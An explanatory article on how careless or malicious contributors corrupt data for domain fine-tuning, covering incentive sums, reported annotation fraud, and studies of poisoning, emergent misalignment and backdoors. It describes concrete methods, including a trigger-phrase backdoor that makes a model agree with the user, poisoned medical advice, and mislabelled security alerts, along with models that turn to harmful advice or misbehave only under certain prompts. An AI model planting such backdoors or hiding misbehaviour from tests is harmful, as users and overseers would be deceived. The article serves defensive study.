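# Poisoned and low-quality data from contributors in the fine-tuning of AI models for a specific domain

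## Who supplies the data for fine-tuning, and why would some of it be bad?

In fine-tuning, developers take an AI model that has already learned from a large body of general data and train it further on a small set of examples chosen for one task or field. They use this method to make domain models, which specialize in a field such as medicine, law or computer security. The examples come from sources such as hired specialists, volunteers, ordinary users and institutions with their own records. A contributor is anyone who supplies examples, ratings or model updates for fine-tuning.

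Some contributors supply bad data, for different reasons. Low-quality data is wrong, random, copied or machine-written work that someone submits to save effort, without intending to change the model. Poisoned data is data that someone submits to change how the model behaves. A check that discourages a lazy worker may do nothing to stop someone determined to poison the model. Researchers, some in computer security and some in the economics of incentives, study what bad data does to a model, how well a developer can find it or limit the harm, and whether payment rules can make careful, honest work the contributor's best choice.

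### From a general model to a domain model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, a computer has the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a stretch of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Repeating this across a large part of the public web produces a pre-trained model, which can continue almost any text but isn't particularly suited to answering a doctor's question.

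*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of the later training stages. Instruction tuning comes first and trains the model on sample instructions and answers. Preference learning then adjusts the model using human judgements of which answers are better. Those who need a model for a specific task or domain fine-tune it last. Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

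The simplest fine-tuning data is a question paired with an answer for the model to imitate. Training makes the model more likely to give that answer, whether or not it is correct. Producing these examples takes a lot of labour. According to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), people must sort and annotate thousands of items before a model can learn to write an autopsy report.

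Preference data asks less of the contributor. He sees a prompt $x$ and two candidate answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and marks the one he thinks better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe two ways of using these marks. A developer can first train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$, and then train the main model towards answers with high scores. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

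$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The reward model learns the scores that best reproduce the contributors' marks, so errors in the marks cause errors in the scores. The other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs.

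Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, and many developers avoid it by means of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, do this to keep down the platform's costs. To see the saving, take a single layer whose weights form a table $W$ of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds to it the product of two thin tables:

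$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 of the original. That makes fine-tuning feasible for a hospital or a small firm. But the add-on affects every answer, so whatever it learned from the contributors' data reaches the user.

They have a good deal of say in what it learns, because domain sets are small. Suppose fifty specialists write a hundred examples each, making 5,000. Each specialist then accounts for 2% of the set. Someone who puts a hundred pages on the open web, where a developer gathers a billion pages for pre-training, accounts for one part in ten million. The gap is a factor of 200,000, and it widens in the corners of a field: if only two of the fifty know children's heart disease, those two supply nearly everything the model learns about it at this stage. (Share is a rough measure.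 For backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when a certain word or feature is in the input, the plain number of bad examples may matter more.)

He et al. argue that poison planted during instruction tuning often fades because preference learning afterwards trains the model to behave differently. Domain fine-tuning usually comes last, so there may be no later training to weaken the effect of poisoned data.

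### Four routes by which data arrives

Paid annotators are the best-documented source of fine-tuning data. Scale AI, one of the large data suppliers, said in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) that it used employees and contractors around the world for annotation and human feedback. The work has since shifted towards more skilled workers. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who take side work, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Mercor, a supplier that recruits such people, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

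That article follows a former content marketer, under the name Katya, into a project where several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours. Managers spoke only of "the client" and never told her whose model she was training. They paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She liked the work and thought the pay was good, but a worker in her position has little reason to care how the finished model turns out, or to build a reputation on a project that may end within a week.

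Anyone can publish a dataset on an open upload platform such as Hugging Face, and a developer who needs legal questions or radiology notes can download it and train on it without a contract with the uploader. The uploader may be a university group or someone using a pseudonym. Uploaders usually aren't paid, so the developer can't withhold payment if the data turns out to be bad.

Users also supply data, often without thinking of it as a contribution. Hao and Duan list the signals that chat applications collect: ratings of an answer, requests for a new one, and corrections in the next message. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found from internal documents that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real users' chats and rating ChatGPT's replies. Either the users or the contractors can make this kind of data worse.

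Federated fine-tuning is for contributors who cannot or will not hand over their records. For example, several hospitals each receive a copy of the model and train it on their own patients' files. Each returns only the resulting change in the weights, and a central server averages the changes and sends out the new version. LoRA makes this easier because the hospitals and the server can exchange a small add-on instead of a whole model. Since the records stay private, the developer never sees the examples and cannot check them for errors.

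He et al. think that much of the literature on poisoning assumes too much about how easily a wrongdoer can tamper with training data. They point out that developers keep this data private and clean it, and that sets for domain fine-tuning are small enough to check properly. This seems right about outsiders, but contributors are invited in by the developer. Checking their work also takes expertise the developer may lack. A team of programmers that hired cardiologists for their knowledge may be able to read 5,000 of their answers in a week or two without being able to tell which are wrong.

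### What a contributor stands to gain

A simple sum helps to sort out the motives. Let $w$ be the payment a contributor receives, $c$ the cost to him of the effort he puts in, and $g$ whatever he gains from a change in the model, compared with the model that honest work would have produced. His payoff is

$$U = w - c + g$$

The developer sees the submission and sets the payment. It does not see the effort, a difficulty that *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) places at the centre of its model of annotation. Nor does it see $g$. Take a task that pays $10 and costs a careful person $6 in time and concentration. The honest worker has no stake in the model, so $g = 0$ and he comes out $4 ahead. (All the figures in these examples are invented.)

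The careless worker has no stake in the model either. He differs only in noticing that clicking at random costs him $1 instead of $6. If nobody checks, he makes $9. If the developer catches bad work with probability $q$ and refuses to pay for it, he makes $10(1-q) - 1$ on average, which is more than the honest $4 as long as $q$ is below one half. If checks catch a fifth of bad work, he still expects $7. He need not mean any harm; Liu and colleagues assume no bad intent in their annotators and mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of poor work.

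They model this contributor as someone who judges some items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Suppose careful readers would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and he is careful on 40% of items. He then marks A with probability $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.66$. His labels still favor A, but less strongly. This is the mildest form of the problem, and it occurs only when the errors are random. If he pastes in answers from a chatbot instead, he and others who do this will tend to make the same mistakes, which do not cancel out.

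Some contributors exaggerate their reports because they want the model to lean towards their own view. Suppose ten people state how likely it is that answer A is better, and the developer takes the average. Nine say 0.5, and the tenth honestly believes 0.7. If he reports 0.7, the average is 0.52; if he reports 1.0, it is 0.55, which is closer to what he thinks is right. If each hundredth of movement in his direction is worth $1 to him, exaggerating gains him an extra $3. He still bears the full $6 cost of forming an opinion, so he ends up with $10 - 6 + 3 = 7$ dollars, against $4 for reporting honestly. A spot check for carelessness will not catch him, since he has read everything attentively, and he is hard to distinguish from someone who sincerely holds an extreme opinion. Where a platform pays by measured contribution to the model, exaggerating might raise his pay $w$ as well as his gain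 $g$ from influencing the model.

Hao and Duan build their model around people of this sort, but their evidence that such people exist comes from outside AI training. They cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who overstate the chance of rain, and explain it as an attempt to influence a platform's combined forecast. They also cite workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who claim experience or devices they do not have to get better-paid work. These workers lie for $w$ and have no interest in any model. Of the three motives, shading for influence has the most developed theory but the least evidence from actual fine-tuning.

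For the saboteur, $g$ is large and comes from the harm he does. He may want a medical model to recommend a certain product, or he may simply want it to fail. Suppose success is worth $30 to him and making convincing bad examples costs him $8 of effort, more than honest work would. Suppose also that the developer's checks catch 60% of bad submissions, and that he loses both the pay and the effect when caught. He expects $0.4 \times (10 + 30) - 8 = 8$ dollars, twice the $4 from honest work. The same checks already make careless work less profitable than honest work, at $0.4 \times 10 - 1 = 3$ dollars. They would have to catch more than 70% of bad submissions to make honest work the better choice for the saboteur, and that optimistically assumes they catch carefully made poison as often as gibberish. If the developer stops paying altogether, the saboteur still expects $4, so he might well contribute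 for free.

### What has come to light

The largest known case of careless work is Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme, which supplied training data for Google's models. Sam Blum reported on it in *Inc.* in June 2025, using the company's internal documents. Techmeme's *Internal docs* summarises his finding as a flood of shoddy work from unqualified contractors. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the programme was meant to employ experts, but between March 2023 and April 2024 it took in large amounts of material labelled spam in the documents, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers were paid anyway, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. A former queue manager remembered 800 spammers joining the team at once and said that nobody verified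 the degrees clients had asked for.

In the payoff sum, $q$ was close to zero and $w$ was the same for nonsense as for expertise. Scale AI disputes the story. Its spokesperson told *Inc.* that it was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to find and remove spam before any data went to a customer. The documents and the former staff's accounts are good evidence that contributors submitted bad data, but they don't show how much of it got past the filters to Google. No one has published a measurement of its effect on a Google model. Landymore speculates that it may explain some of the search engine's odd AI answers.

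Scale AI was also careless with its own files. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* recounts Business Insider's finding that the company ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI through documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The 85 documents that Business Insider reviewed included internal instructions and training data. Outsiders could have tampered with the editable documents, but this access doesn't show that anyone did.

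A developer may not know who is doing the work. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by the research group AlgorithmWatch, describes a trade in annotator accounts, mostly for Scale AI's platform Outlier. Outlier's pay depends on the country, so someone in Kenya or India can earn more through a European or American account. Reporters joined the trade under false names. One seller asked $70 for an account that he said paid $35 an hour, then asked for another $30 and another $50, and never delivered it, so part of this trade is fraud against the buyers. Another trader wanted a Spaniard's identity papers to open an account himself, and planned to route his connection through a Spanish home address. He claimed to get ten false accounts ready every day. When the reporters advertised for someone to work a rented account for 40% of its earnings, six people in Kenya answered. One said that the Canadian owner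 of the account he was already using gave him half.

None of this proves that the work is bad. The man with the Canadian account claimed long experience and said that platforms suspend accounts for poor submissions, which gives him a reason to do the job well. But his 40% share of a $10 task is only $4, so careful work is worthwhile to him only if he values the effort at less than that, as he may where wages are low. A more serious problem is that one person can be counted as many contributors. One Kenyan organiser said that Outlier had blocked forty accounts of his. If one person controls forty accounts, an average across accounts counts that person forty times, and someone who wants to influence a model could buy accounts as easily as someone who wants wages. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check, and that it monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious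 accounts after investigation.

Chatbots have since become the usual tool of careless workers. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and were constantly fired for it. Another admitted using it because they needed "a little boost", and showed Cox what appeared to be their dismissal letter. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts forbid using AI for tasks, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

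Dismissals count only the people who were caught. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) estimates how common AI use is among survey workers overall. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 49 on Mechanical Turk. They recorded what each person copied and pasted, and asked at the end whether they had used AI. They flagged 8% of the people on Prolific and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk for AI use. Everyone in both groups had an approval rating above 98%, so a high rating did not rule out AI use. The flagged people took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest, though the difference could be due to chance.

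The samples are small, and the researchers had no independent way to confirm who had used a chatbot. The task was also a survey, which pays little and asks for opinions, so the 83.7% can't be assumed to hold for lawyers paid by the hour. In an earlier study that Xu and Malkin cite, Mechanical Turk workers summarised texts, which is closer to writing training examples, and an estimated 33% to 46% of them used a language model. Still, the tenfold difference between two platforms running the same survey suggests that the choice of supplier matters a great deal.

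Deliberate sabotage by a paid contributor has also occurred on a small scale. Another contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox that they sometimes rated at random and sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose, to damage the training. In the earlier example, careful raters choose answer A 90% of the time. If one of ten raters tosses a coin instead, the share of votes for A falls to 86%. If that rater always picks the answer they think is worse, it falls to 82%, twice the drop. The contractor doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of others rating too. That doubt is reasonable for a project of that size, but less so for one with ten raters in a narrow field.

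Organised sabotage has mostly targeted pre-training rather than fine-tuning. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as a call to website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages, so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect it. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The group says it regards machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and wants to damage it; a source told *The Register* that its members work for major American AI companies. Stuff (2026) places data poisoning in the tradition of hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. The group's members are saboteurs in the full sense, with no pay and a large $g$. However, their data reaches models through the open web and therefore through pre-training, where each page has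 almost no influence, and no one has shown that the campaign has harmed a model.

People who want to corrupt general chatbots could also target models built for a specific domain. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that the large developers filter their data heavily, and that the systems of hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive targets because they have narrower datasets and fewer checks. This is a judgement about how vulnerable those systems are, and the article cites no attack on one.

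Anti-AI activists had an apparent success in June 2026, when the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI answers stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) traces this partly to members of a Reddit forum who had been posting the story as bait, and partly to the software's poor job of combining its sources. A search tool can repeat a false post it has just retrieved without any change to the model's weights, which is easily confused with poisoning the model in fine-tuning. Removing the post may also remove the false answer, whereas a model that learned the falsehood in fine-tuning would still retain it.

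## What does wrong or slanted data do to a domain model?

The harm from wrong examples depends on how many there are and how they are distributed across topics. Suppose a developer has 25 topics with 40 correct examples each, 1,000 in all, and contributors add 100 wrong ones. If the wrong examples are spread evenly, they make up 4 of the 44 examples on each topic, or 9%, and the most common answer on every topic is still the right one. If all 100 are on a single topic, they make up 100 of its 140 examples, or 71%, and the model learns the wrong answer there. It still gets the other 24 topics right, so a developer who looks only at average accuracy sees a drop of just 4 points.

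The most common answer matters because training pushes a model to give each answer a probability close to its share of the examples. Scattered errors can therefore still cause some mistakes. After training on the set with evenly spread errors, a model that always gives its most likely answer would make no mistakes, but one that draws its answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots do to some degree, would be wrong about 9% of the time.

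Errors can also be concentrated on one wrong answer. Take a question with $k$ possible answers, and let $p$ be the share of training examples that give a wrong one. If the errors spread evenly over the $k-1$ wrong answers, the right answer remains the commonest as long as

$$1-p > \frac{p}{k-1}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \frac{k-1}{k}$$

With twelve possible answers, a model could in theory still learn the right one when almost 92% of the examples are wrong, provided the errors are spread evenly across the other eleven. If the errors all name the same wrong answer, the limit drops to 50%. Real models tolerate far fewer errors, because they have few examples and must generalise from them to new questions.

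Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how wrong labels affect a small model that sorts messages, for instance by choosing the department that should handle a customer's request. After training on 2,818 examples, the model sorted 86.9% of new messages correctly. Replacing 10% of the labels with random wrong ones caused no detectable loss. Replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7. When Khan and Misri instead replaced 20% of the labels with the option the model most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. By their rough estimate, the full set with random errors trained the model as well as about 1,100 clean examples would, and the set with easily confused labels as well as about 455. Each result comes from a single training run. The experiment also can't show whether the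 easily confused labels did more harm because the errors were consistent with each other or because they were plausible.

Random errors did more harm in smaller datasets. With half as many examples, the same 20% error rate lowered the score by 5.6 points instead of 3.4, which is a concern for narrow fields where examples are scarce.

A language model wrote all of Khan and Misri's examples, so their data gives some idea of how machine-written labels go wrong. They had an unrelated model relabel the test messages, and its labels differed from the originals in 3.5% of cases. In 16 of the 33 differences on multiple-choice questions, it chose the easily confused option, compared with about nine expected from choosing at random among the wrong options. A stricter count gives 11, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the worry that pasted chatbot answers share the same mistakes.

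### What wrong answers cost in accuracy

Mistakes in the answers matter far more than mistakes in the questions. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the two on three older models, GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. In one task, the models classified reviews as positive or negative. Typing errors in as many as 40% of the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point. Reversing 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by between about half a point and four points, and reversing 40% lowered Qwen2's from 94.4% to 57.7%, not much better than chance. Because there are only two possible labels, every mislabeled positive review is marked negative, so the errors can't scatter across several wrong labels. Individual figures from this study need caution, because Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of its labels reversed than with none.

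Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested fields more typical of domain models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time in programming, finance, health and law, varying the share of wrong answers from 10% to 90%. Another language model then graded the results on 100 new questions per field. The table shows how many answers out of roughly 100 the grading model rated poor or dangerous when the errors in the training data were obvious.

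| Wrong answers in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The damage is slight when up to a quarter of the training answers are wrong and grows steeply once wrong answers outnumber right ones, which fits the argument about the most common answer. But Ouyang and colleagues write in their abstract that 10% to 25% of wrong data dramatically degrades performance. Their best evidence is a drop in "excellent" grades. Unmodified GPT-4o earned that grade on 78 of 100 legal questions, and the version trained with 10% wrong answers earned it on 9. However, they never trained a model on correct answers alone. The correct examples may have been plainer than GPT-4o's usual answers, in which case the top grades would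 have fallen even without errors.

They also tested subtle errors, such as telling an inventor that American patents go to whoever had the idea first, when they go to whoever files first. With 75% of the training answers subtly wrong, the grader marked down only 10 legal answers, compared with 41 when the errors were obvious. Subtle errors may do less damage, or the grader may have missed them. A developer who relies on an automatic grader would also have trouble telling which.

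### Damage that a good score can hide

Deliberate poisoners can target one topic without affecting the rest of the model. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, did this using notes on real hospital patients. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on answers that discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or ordered needless scans. GPT-4o recommended a vaccine for 99.5% of patients when trained on clean answers, but for only 20.4% when trained on poisoned ones. Its rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. The effects grew with the share of poisoned examples.

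Yang and colleagues then tested the GPT-4o versions on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. The version that discouraged vaccines scored 78.9%, about three points below its clean counterpart. The drug version lost less than a point, and the version that ordered needless scans did slightly better than the clean one. These questions cover all of medicine, so a model can do well on them and still give bad advice about vaccines.

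Exam scores can miss much broader damage too. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-weight model, on various mixtures of bad medical advice, corrected advice and ordinary chat. Every version scored within a point of the original on medical exam benchmarks, but when a language model graded their written answers to medical questions, their scores differed by more than fifty points out of a hundred. The training evidently left intact the knowledge needed to pick the right option from a list, even where the model had stopped using that knowledge in its advice.

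Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, studied a different field, the sorting of security alerts. Companies receive far more alerts than their staff can read, and a model can discard the harmless ones. The researchers made up 1,000 simple alerts, each with a user's name, a description of a suspicious program and a label, benign or malicious. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice and labelled them all benign. They then trained two small models on the combined data, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 4 billion.

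Before any training, the models sorted 18.0% and 17.3% of alerts correctly. Training on clean data raised this to 96% for Llama and 86% for Qwen. Training on poisoned data raised both to 82.7%, which a security team would take for a great improvement if it compared them only with the untrained models. But in a separate test, both poisoned models labeled all of Alice's malicious alerts benign. Poisoning doesn't fully explain this, since the cleanly trained Qwen also labeled 71% of them benign, and the cleanly trained Llama 20%.

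Karlsen and Eilertsen interpret the result as a blind spot for one user, but the poisoned models may have learned to call every alert benign. The untrained Qwen marked all of Alice's alerts malicious. If it did the same for every user, its 17.3% score on the general test is the share of malicious alerts in that test. A model that called everything benign would then score 100 − 17.3 = 82.7%, exactly what both poisoned models scored. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report the results for malicious alerts from other users, which would show which interpretation is right. Either way, accuracy was the wrong measure, because about 85% of the original alerts were benign and a model could score well without catching any attacks.

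### Bad answers in one field, bad behaviour in others

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on bad answers in one narrow field makes a model behave badly in others.

Wrong answers in other fields can cause the same problem as insecure code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had a language model write right and wrong answers to thousands of questions in fields including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it misbehave on unrelated questions, while fine-tuning on the right answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a version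 trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues begin their explanation with pre-training, in which a model is trained on text by and about every sort of character. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components, and found one component that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misbehaviour, and weakening it in the misaligned versions reduced their misbehaviour. So a model may fit a set of bad answers by becoming more like a character who would give them, and such a character would also give other harmful advice, such as to rob a bank.

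If this is right, wrong advice on a hundred topics can still have a concentrated effect, since all of it suggests the same kind of speaker. Poisoners and careless workers may also affect a model differently. The wrong answers in these experiments came from a model instructed to be wrong, and they are wrong in a consistent way. Random clicks and gibberish suggest no particular character, so they might cause less emergent misalignment, though these experiments did not test them.

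The share of wrong answers needed to cause misalignment depends on the field. Wang and colleagues varied that share in a training set of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code, the share had to reach 75%. In both fields, the internal component was already more active at 5% wrong answers, when the model's replies still looked normal.

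Ouyang and colleagues used the same model and the same number of examples but found a higher threshold. In finance, when half the training answers were wrong, off-topic misbehaviour was negligible or absent. At 75% wrong, graders judged 9.5% of replies harmful when the training errors were obvious and 5% when they were subtle. At 90%, the figures were 22.5% for obvious errors and 38.9% for subtle ones. For code, they found no off-topic misbehaviour, even at 90%. The two studies' results may differ partly because Ouyang and colleagues set the model to give its single most likely reply, which could hide occasional misbehaviour.

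One contributor in fifty would fall far short of even the lower threshold. Wrong answers could make up a quarter of the data in a project overrun by spammers, or in one where most people paste from the same unreliable chatbot.

### How much correct data reverses it

Wang and colleagues found that surprisingly little data could correct the misalignment. They took the version of GPT-4o they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After about 120 examples, the share of misaligned replies had dropped to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the share to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code, so the retraining had improved its general behavior more than it had fixed the original fault.

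In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt such quick recoveries. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to correct the model, and it then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model no longer resisted the second round.

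Epifano's experiments, which kept answer lengths roughly equal, suggest that repair works but takes more data, and that the kind of data matters. After training on equal parts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, 28.5% of the model's coherent replies to general questions were misaligned. Further training on 1,712 corrected medical answers reduced this to 2.4%, while the same number of ordinary chat examples reduced it only to 14.9%. Correct answers to other medical questions worked as well as corrections of the original bad ones, so a developer doesn't need to know which examples were wrong. After training on either kind of medical data, the quality of the model's medical answers was still more than ten points below where it had started.

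Epifano also tried changing the data before training. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers lowered the rate of misaligned replies from 28.5% to 26.8%, a change small enough to be chance. Replacing the same answers with correct ones lowered it to 19.5%. Deleting half of the bad answers gave a rate of 26.3%, while correcting half gave 14.1%. These results favor paying someone to redo a contributor's bad work over just deleting it.

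Low rates of misbehaviour on general questions may still be misleading. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model passed the usual tests but misbehaved again when the prompt asked for an answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the insecure programs. Mixing the good and bad data from the start had a similar result, and some misbehaviour remained under such prompts even when only 5% of the examples were insecure code.

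In another of their experiments, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned the connection from the pattern in the data, although no one had planted the word "fishing" as a trigger.

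This is a particular problem for domain models. A medical model trained on bad medical answers constantly receives prompts that resemble the bad examples, whereas a general chatbot may seldom receive them. The general questions in a standard misalignment test are also the ones that the medical model's users are least likely to ask.

### Slanted data and the size of the model

Contributors can slant a model without writing anything plainly false. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) imagined a company that wants balanced articles to train a news-editing model but collects too many from one side. They built sets of 5,000 examples, mostly passages from books, with 0.5% to 2% made up of hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News presenter. After five training passes through such data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to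 the maximum for bias on new questions about him.

It may seem odd that 2% of the data can do this when emergent misalignment takes 25% or more. But hardly anything else in the set concerned Biden. A hundred hostile answers are a small part of 5,000 examples and almost everything the model saw about him in fine-tuning, like the 100 wrong examples that landed on one topic. The same would go for one drug or one legal doctrine that few other contributors write about. (Slanted ratings work differently.)

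The main purpose of the study was to find out whether size protects a model. Bowen and colleagues trained 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on the slanted set and two others. One contained helpful answers to dangerous requests. The other planted a backdoor in programming answers, a case where the number of bad examples counts for more than their share, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They scored how much bad behaviour each model had picked up, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fitted a line of the form

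$$\text{score} = \alpha + \beta \ln N$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $\alpha$ depends on the model family and the share of poison. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models learn more from the same bad data. After five passes $\beta$ was 0.063 for the dangerous requests and 0.040 for the slanted answers. A model ten times larger would thus score about 0.15 higher on the first and 0.09 higher on the second. Both results were statistically significant. The backdoor result pointed the same way but could be chance.

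Google's Gemma-2 was the only model family that went against the trend: its larger versions picked up less of the bad behaviour than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the large versions were unusually robust or the smallest one unusually vulnerable.

Later tests have given mixed support to the idea that larger models are more vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested GPT-4o and twelve open models with up to 671 billion weights for emergent misalignment from insecure code. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. Among the open models, only the two largest chat models, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. With medical data, the correlation rose to 0.90. They also cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion weights in which the larger ones were, if anything, less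 misaligned, though that result wasn't significant. Models under 200 billion weights aren't necessarily safe, since bad medical advice thoroughly misaligned Epifano's 14-billion-weight model. Yang and colleagues saw little difference between the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama-2 as they raised the share of poisoned medical answers.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how much of a slant planted in pre-training remained after clean instruction tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the slant, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. The apparent conflict with Bowen and colleagues, who tested much larger models, disappears if larger models learn more from whatever data comes last, good or bad. In a domain model, the last data is usually the contributors' data.

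## How few poisoned examples does it take, and does clean data dilute them?

The harm from wrong answers depends largely on their share of the data, because correct answers to similar questions counteract them. Clean data does less to counteract a backdoor, because honest contributors have no reason to write its trigger, the odd phrase or other feature that switches it on. A backdoor's success therefore depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples in the training data, however much clean data surrounds them. In some experiments, clean data even strengthened the backdoor.

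### How a model learns a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A developer fine-tunes a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. A poisoner adds "Quartz ledger:" to the start of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. Only the phrase distinguishes these questions from the rest, so the model learns to agree with the user when the phrase appears. After training, the model still answers "Lima" when a user suggests Quito, but it answers "Quito" if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

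The model's accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88% because none of the test questions contains the trigger phrase. A tester would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor. Researchers therefore measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. This rate can be close to 100% in a model with normal test scores.

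Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat any text containing a chosen phrase as negative, or produce useless output when the phrase appeared. They noted that developers were collecting training examples from users and from public projects that anyone could join. In one experiment, the trigger was "James Bond", and the poison taught models to label negative texts about him as positive. With enough poison, models with 3 and 11 billion weights mislabelled nearly all such texts in thirteen tasks that were not part of the training, while their accuracy on other texts did not change.

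Wan and colleagues chose their poisoned examples with the help of a much simpler model, which also helps to explain why clean data may not dilute a backdoor. The simple model counts the words in a text and gives each word a weight. If $x_i$ is the number of times word $i$ appears and $w_i$ is its weight, the probability that the text is positive is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Tx_T)}}$$

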